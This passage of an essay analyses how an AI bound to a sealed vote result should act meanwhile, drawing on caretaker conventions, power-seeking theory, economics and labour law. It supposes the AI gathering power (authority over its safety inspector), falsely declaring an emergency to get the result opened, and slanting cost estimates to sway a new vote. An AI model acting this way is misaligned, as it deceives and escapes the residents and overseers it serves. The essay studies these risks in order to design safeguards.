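In general, the choice of future tasks and their weights is also unsettled. The valley has only two tasks, but their weights still matter. Suppose the AI loses *L* points, multiplied by its credence in a result, if it makes that result unachievable. At a credence of 0.9 in the reservoir, it loses 0.1*L* by destroying the forest. Starting the reservoir is worth 90 and preparing is worth 70, so *L* has to exceed 200 to keep the AI from starting. At 0.99, *L* has to exceed 2,900. A fixed *L* therefore gives less protection as the AI becomes more confident, which is when it needs restraining.

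A flat deduction, the same whatever the AI's credence, works better. If the AI loses slightly more than 30 points for making either result unachievable, it will prepare for both even when it is certain of the result, because starting a project is never worth more than 100. The assembly would have to define "unachievable" before the interim begins, perhaps as any score below 60 for the project concerned. Otherwise the AI could avoid the deduction by felling the forest one tree at a time, since the loss of each tree would look harmless.

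### What caretaker governments do

Governments face a similar problem around elections, when ministers still hold office but may soon lose it. In Australia, a caretaker period starts when the governor-general dissolves the House of Representatives and lasts until the result is clear or, if the government loses, until a new one takes office. After the polls close, the government is much like an AI awaiting a sealed result, because people have voted but the government may not yet know whom they chose.

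Ordinary administration continues throughout. In its guidance, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asks the government to avoid significant appointments, major contracts or undertakings, and major policy decisions likely to commit its successor. Whether a contract is major depends on its value and on whether it is routine or politically contentious. If a contract can't wait, the minister can consult the opposition, or the department can include a clause that lets an incoming government end it. If a post can't stay empty, the government can fill it temporarily.

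These practices would suit the valley well. The AI could hire a site manager for three months at a time but put off appointing the director of the future dam. It could rent surveying equipment without asking, but before it signed any large contract, one representative from each camp would have to agree, neither of whom knows the result.

A cancellation clause can make it worthwhile to order early. Suppose that ordering turbines before the result is opened gains 10 points if the reservoir won and loses 15 if the forest did. If the AI's credence that the reservoir won is 0.6, the order has an expected value of zero. If a right to cancel reduces the gain to 8 and the loss to 3, the expected value rises to 3.6 points.

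Caretaker conventions aren't law, so they depend on ministers fearing criticism and expecting to be in opposition one day. Because an AI might do neither, the assembly would need to write the conventions into the mandate and have contractors and banks refuse orders that break them.

### When hedging means gathering power

Keeping options open also carries a risk. An AI that doesn't know whether it will have to build a reservoir or plant a forest has a reason to collect money, machinery and influence over officials, because they are useful for both.

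Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by asking how well an agent in a given situation could do under each of many possible goals, and taking the average. For a situation *s* and a reward function *R*, the formula is

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

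*V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect from *s* onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent cannot control it.

Suppose each possible ending has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one ending can expect a value of 1/2. If it can choose the better of two, it can expect 2/3, and with three it can expect 3/4. More options therefore give the agent more power, even though we haven't specified its goal.

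An AI awaiting a sealed result calculates nearly the same thing. If *V*ᵣ and *V*ₓ are the most it could achieve for the reservoir and for the forest from its present position, it tries to reach the opening with the highest possible value of

0.6 × *V*ᵣ + 0.4 × *V*ₓ

This is what Turner and colleagues call power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, except that here there are only two goals. For most of the time before the result is opened, then, the AI's actual task is to seek power over the valley.

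Ordinary agents have a goal that is fixed from the start. For these agents, Turner and colleagues prove that if one side of a choice offers a copy of the other side's options plus some more, then the best plan under most reward functions is to choose the side with more. A switched-off agent has only one possible ending, while one that stays on usually has many, so most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

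The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and actions, that the agent can see all of them and always finds the best plan, and that the options have the right kind of symmetry. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large AI systems might behave this way, and they expect later work to extend the theory to systems that learn their behaviour. Counting reward functions also doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

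The theorem relies only on the structure of the choices, which answers sceptics' objection that such fears come from a habit of seeing human instincts in machines. But even for an ideal agent, more power isn't always better, because gaining it can delay reaching the goal. In a small example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move towards less power is best for two thirds of goals.

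These limits are only modestly reassuring in the valley, because the AI's reason to gather resources comes directly from the scores in its mandate rather than from a general tendency among goals. But the AI has only two goals to prepare for, so it gains nothing from resources that would help with neither.

Eckersley is more hopeful about uncertainty. He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He argues that agents certain of the best course have more reason to remove anyone who might obstruct it, and compares this with the link between moral certainty and totalitarian politics. In the valley, an uncertain AI might well tolerate residents who oppose the dam, because they threaten only one project. The conjecture's exception is worrying, though, because a safety inspector, a court or an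 official with an off switch can halt either project and so threatens both.

### Limits on what the AI may acquire

A mandate could limit what the AI acquires by capping its spending, forbidding it to gain control over people or over things that others need, and making everything it acquires the property of the assembly, which collects it when the result is opened. The invented figures below test the first two limits. Each acquisition adds the same number of points to the AI's preparation whichever project won.

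| Acquisition | Price | Points gained | Allowed under a cap of $300,000? | Allowed under a ban on control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rented excavators | $200,000 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusive contracts with every builder in the district | $500,000 | 10 | No | No |
| Authority to overrule the safety inspector | Nothing | 6 | Yes | No |

Without limits, the AI takes all three and raises its score from 70 to 90. Residents can no longer find anyone to mend a roof, but the score doesn't count their roofs. The cap stops the exclusive contracts and lowers the score to 80, but the AI keeps authority over its own inspector, because influence may cost no money. The ban on control leaves the AI with the excavators and a score of 74. A mandate needs both limits, because without the cap, the AI could rent a hundred excavators.

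Returning everything to the assembly matters most when the result is opened, because the AI then has the least reason to defer and shouldn't also be holding a year's worth of stored money and machinery.

Limits on acquisition also make hedging less rewarding, so the AI stops hedging at a lower credence. Suppose extra resources wouldn't improve an immediate start on the right project, which already scores 100. If the AI has a credence of 0.8 that the reservoir won, starting it has an expected score of 80. An AI without limits would keep preparing, which scores 90, but an AI limited to the excavators would start the reservoir, because preparing would score only 74. The assembly therefore has to combine these limits with the flat deduction for making a result unachievable.

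### An assistant that builds without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to act usefully before it knows its goal. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a human and an assistant work on the same house, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both earn a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose a point for each wrong one. The grid allows more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind.

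Standard trial-and-error training failed because early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. The best variant completed about 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated guessing from acting. Their system predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and uses both predictions to search for good moves. It built about 27 per cent of the house and cut a simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. The share of the house that the pair completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent.

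The researchers also tested it with people, who each built the same house five times, once for practice and then with a different kind of help, or none, each time. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. On average they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert in person.

Some of the assistant's actions resemble sensible work in the valley. It dug out the foundations once the human had marked the outline, which requires little knowledge of the finished house. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the rest of the excess.

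In one variant, to make training easier, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead. An AI in the valley that earned credit only for its own work would have the same reason to keep local contractors off the site.

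The experiment is encouraging evidence that an AI can act well under uncertainty, but the assistant succeeded by working out the goal from the human's moves, which a seal is meant to prevent. The AI in the valley would have far fewer clues when choosing its foundations. A misplaced block in Minecraft takes one action to remove, while the AI's mistakes in the valley would be harder to repair.

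## What does acting without the result cost?

The loss from a sealed result is the difference between what the AI would score if it knew the winner from the first day and what it scores without knowing. Over twelve months in the valley, the AI loses 30 points if it prepares for both projects and 50 if it does nothing. If it prepares only for the reservoir, with a credence of 0.6 that the reservoir won, it loses 40 on average.

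### How the cost grows with time

Suppose the losses from preparing and from standing idle build up evenly over the twelve months. After *m* months, preparing for both scores 100 − 30*m*/12 and standing idle scores 100 − 50*m*/12. Suppose also that a wrong start ruins the site at once, so gambling on the reservoir averages 60 whenever the result is opened.

| Length of the interim | Prepare for both | Stand idle | Start the reservoir | Credence above which the AI stops preparing for both |
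|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97.5 | 95.8 | 60 | 0.975 |
| 4 months | 90 | 83.3 | 60 | 0.9 |
| 8 months | 80 | 66.7 | 60 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 70 | 50 | 60 | 0.7 |
| 18 months | 55 | 25 | 60 | 0.55 |

Idling is much better than gambling on the reservoir if the seal lasts four months, just as good at 9.6 months, and worse at a year. Preparing for both outcomes is better than gambling only if the seal ends before the sixteenth month, so under an eighteen-month seal the AI would start the reservoir on the first day.

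The AI also needs a higher credence to commit to one outcome when the interim is shorter. At a credence of 0.8, it starts the reservoir if it has a year to wait, but prepares for both outcomes if it has only four months.

These comparisons depend on how fast a wrong start does damage. If the contractors fell the old trees in the first week, the assumption of immediate ruin is about right. If the damage builds up evenly over the year, a wrong start scores about 67 after four months and gambling averages about 87, which is worse than preparing for both but better than standing idle. So idling for four months beats gambling only if the AI would do something early on that nobody could undo.

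When a seal falls can matter as much as how long it lasts. If foresters can plant young trees only from November to February, a four-month seal over those months could delay the forest by a year, while an eight-month seal from March to October would not overlap the planting season.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a choice much like the one in the valley. Someone must decide whether to develop a stretch of wilderness before knowing how much people will value it in its natural state. The owner can develop wild land later but can't turn developed land back into wilderness, so only preservation lets them act on what they learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation an extra value, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

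Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Acting without the result lowers the average score of the AI in the valley by 28 points. Suppose the AI prepares for both projects for a year, then has to choose without learning who won because the trustees have lost their keys. It builds the reservoir and scores an average of 0.6 × 70, or 42. If it learns the result first, it scores 70. An AI that ignored the upcoming opening of the result, such as one with a fixed-mix goal, would start building the reservoir at once.

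*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined this kind of mistake using a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

The economist Ben Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the valley, preparing for both outcomes instead of starting the reservoir loses 30 points if the reservoir won, or 18 on average. It saves 70 points if the forest won, or 28 on average, so the AI should wait. If the AI's credence that the reservoir won were 0.8, waiting would lose 24 points on average and save only 14, so the AI should commit.

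Money spent on a project can be as hard to recover as a lost forest. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which can't readily be converted to another use. The same is true of a half-built dam. A newly started forest reserve may be easier to reverse, since engineers could still flood it. Suppose the AI scores 55 instead of 0 if it starts the forest but the reservoir won. Starting the forest then has an expected score of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 55, or 73, which is higher than preparing for both. The AI would start the project that probably lost because it is easier to undo. This may be sensible, but it gives the forest an advantage that didn't come from the vote.

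Acting now can be better than waiting, even when a choice is irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the usual advantage of staying flexible holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later. Residents whose wells are running dry might reasonably prefer some water this summer to the better of two projects next year.

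### When delay does the damage

In an emergency, waiting may have irreversible effects. Suppose an old weir on the river begins to fail in the third month. The AI could strengthen it, which suits the reservoir, or remove it, which suits the forest. Choosing the wrong option loses 20 points. Doing neither lets the weir collapse, which loses 50 points whichever project won.

At a credence of 0.6, strengthening the weir loses 8 points on average and removing it loses 12, so the AI should strengthen it immediately. Knowing the result would save 8 points, but waiting nine months for it would lose 50.

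The assembly could instead open the result early in an emergency. An engineer who doesn't work for the AI should decide what counts as an emergency, because the AI has a reason to declare one. With nine months left, an early opening is worth 22.5 points to an AI that is preparing for both projects, so it might report that a leaking weir is collapsing. Where a tolerable repair exists, as it does here, the engineer could approve it and leave the result sealed.

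### What firms do before elections

Companies often have to decide whether to invest before they know who will govern. In *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) compared firms' spending on buildings and equipment in election and non-election years around the world, allowing for economic conditions and firms' opportunities to grow. Firms invested 4.8 per cent less on average in election years.

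The study covered 248 elections in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stock Investing Amid Election Uncertainty*. The Cato Institute (2011) noted that the firms were publicly traded and the countries almost all industrialised, so the figure may not apply to small businesses or poorer countries. An earlier draft, *Corporate Financial Policy under Political Uncertainty* (Julio and Yook, 2008), put the fall in investment at 4.5 per cent and found that firms also held 5.4 per cent more cash. The fall was larger when the election was close.

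Government spending could also explain the fall in investment, since governments sometimes try to stimulate the economy before an election and their spending could crowd out private investment. To separate this explanation from uncertainty, Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, compared two ways American money enters a foreign country. Direct investment, such as funding a subsidiary's factory, is hard to reverse. Portfolio investment, such as buying shares and bonds, is easier to sell. If general economic conditions drove the fall, both kinds of investment should drop.

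Across 184 elections in 45 countries, direct investment was about 12 per cent lower in the quarter before an election, while portfolio investment showed no such cycle. The results were similar in countries where the law fixes election dates, so the fall doesn't seem to come from governments choosing a convenient moment to call a vote.

Jens, in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, found that investment fell by 5 per cent before elections for US state governors, and by up to 15 per cent among firms especially exposed to politics. Close elections tend to coincide with economic downturns, so a simple comparison could confuse their effects. Jens used governors' term limits to isolate differences in closeness unrelated to the economy. The simple comparison understated the effect of a close race by more than half.

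Some of the lost investment may never return. *Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty (2019)* found that investment recovers after elections but is still lower over the whole election cycle. In Jens's study, the recovery depended on whether voters re-elected the incumbent.

Julio later co-wrote a challenge to related research that measures uncertainty by counting words in newspapers. *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023) examined twelve indices built this way and found that recent economic conditions explained more than half of the variation in most of them. The remaining variation had no effect on investment in most of the researchers' tests. It still included spikes around presidential elections, which casts some doubt on the election studies, though the researchers didn't test election dates directly. They also cautioned that uncertainty may still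 matter even if these indices can't isolate it.

The evidence is better at showing that waiting for the result helps than at showing how much it helps. Some of the projects postponed in the 4.8 per cent spending cut would have been mistakes, so the cut doesn't amount to a loss of 4.8 points. Unlike the AI, the firms face a vote that hasn't happened yet, so they can lobby or donate to campaigns, and they are protecting their profits rather than carrying out the voters' choice. But both are waiting for one piece of political news due on a roughly known date. The contrast between factories and shares suggests that real decision-makers mainly delay decisions they can't easily undo.

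### Changing things at one's peril

US labour law deals with a situation closer to the valley's, because the workers have already voted. On 27 March 1973, the salesmen at a car dealership in Sedalia, Missouri, voted eight to six for a union to represent them. Three more ballots were in dispute, enough to change the outcome. In the following weeks, the dealership set new sales quotas, required more Saturday work, made salesmen pay for the first $100 of damage to their demonstration cars and stopped them leaving for refreshments.

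The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees such elections, settled the dispute almost a year after the vote. It rejected two of the disputed ballots, so the third no longer mattered, and certified the union. Its decision, *Mike O'Connor Chevrolet* (1974), held that an employer "acts at its peril" if it changes working conditions while the outcome is unresolved, unless it has compelling economic reasons. Since the union had won, the dealership should have consulted it before making any of the four changes. The NLRB ordered the dealership to bargain over them and to repay, with interest, any money the salesmen had lost. Good intentions were no defence, the NLRB reasoned, because an employer could otherwise use the delay to weaken the union's position in later negotiations.

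An appeals court refused to enforce that decision in 1975, but on other grounds, and the rule has survived. The NLRB restated it in a footnote to *Longmont United Hospital* (February 2026). The Seventh Circuit (1982), a federal appeals court, explained that once the NLRB certifies a union, the duty to bargain dates back to election day. The certificate therefore confirms a duty that the ballots already created, much as opening the result in a sealed-result mandate confirms a vote that the AI was already bound to carry out.

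Unlike the AI, the employer knows the provisional count and usually wants one side to win. The employer also faces a penalty only if the union wins, so one who is 95 per cent sure that the union lost has little to fear. An AI under the same rule would stop holding back as it became more confident, as it does when it maximises expected value.

The remedy suits some of the AI's actions better than others. Back pay can make up for lost wages, so it is reasonable to let an employer take the risk and pay what it owes afterwards. An assembly could likewise let the AI lay a temporary track across a field, on condition that it restores the field if the track turns out to be useless, but the remedy would not work for clearing an old forest, which no payment would restore.

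A stricter rule applies when employees vote on whether to remove a union they already have. In *W A Krueger Co* (1990), the NLRB held that the employer must keep dealing with the union until the agency certifies the result. Changes the employer makes before then are unlawful even if the union lost. A dissenting member pointed to figures showing that unions that lose such votes and object rarely win in the end. The majority preferred the rule however rarely unions won, because early changes could irreparably damage a union's chances in a rerun. Another appeals court had already refused to treat the two kinds of election differently.

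The stricter rule is the better model for felling the forest. It protects the existing situation whichever result is more likely, so an AI can't get around the rule by becoming more confident about the result.

### A result that voters can't cite

The scores above measure how well the AI carries out the winning project, but a seal also stops anyone who voted from checking the AI's actions against the result. If an assembly announces that the forest won and surveyors then start marking out a dam, residents can complain that the AI is defying the vote. While the result is sealed, they can complain only that the AI is favouring one side.

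That complaint is still useful, and the assembly could make it easier to bring by publishing the wording of the mandate, the scores and a record of every contract the AI signs. Residents could then check whether the AI is preparing for both projects. But they can't tell whether a costly compromise is worth making until the result is opened, when the money has already been spent.

The seal can also make it harder for voters to hold the assembly's members accountable. If members face re-election in month nine of a twelve-month seal, residents must decide whether to keep them without knowing what the assembly decided about the valley. The simplest remedy is to end the seal before the next election. Letting everyone except the AI know the result would also preserve accountability, but the AI would then have far more chances to hear it.

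### When the vote goes stale

A result can stop reflecting what people want before anyone carries it out. A reservoir that won by 52 to 48 loses its majority if, on net, more than 2 in every 100 voters switch to the forest. If it won by 70 to 30, more than 20 would have to switch. Close results therefore become outdated most easily, and a seal is also most useful for these votes.

While the result stays sealed, it is hard to tell whether opinion has shifted since the vote. A new poll might show that 51 per cent of residents now favour the forest, but nobody could compare that figure with the sealed count. Publishing the poll would also give the AI another clue about how people voted.

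The nurses' vote in *Longmont United Hospital* ended in July 2021 with a win for the union. The hospital challenged the result, and nearly two years passed before a court ordered it to bargain. In a dissent from the 2026 decision, one NLRB member argued that such delays tend to erode employees' support for their union because they come to see it as ineffective. This is a legal argument rather than a measurement. The nurses could also learn that their union had won and then see nothing happen, while residents waiting for a sealed result would at least know when to expect action. Still, the case shows how delay can weaken a vote even when the result is upheld.

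If the assembly holds a new vote to replace a stale one, the AI could influence it. Suppose that in the first month the assembly announces that it will hold a new vote at the end of month eight and publish the result right away, and it binds the AI to that result instead of the sealed one. If the AI prepares for both projects until then, it scores 80. If it starts the reservoir immediately and can raise the reservoir's chance of winning to 0.9, for example by slanting its cost estimates, it scores 90, so it gains 10 points by swaying the voters.

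The assembly could reduce the danger by suspending the AI before announcing a new vote and by having someone else estimate the costs. The site would be idle for a while, and residents would still have seen whatever the AI had already done to the valley.

If the assembly can foresee what might change people's minds, it can put the condition on the original ballot. Residents could vote for "a reservoir, unless surveyors find a fault under the dam site" or for a forest reserve. If the surveyors found a fault in month six, the AI could stop preparing for a dam without a new vote, and nobody would need to open the envelope. The surveyors would have to be independent of the AI, since their findings would determine what the AI had to build.
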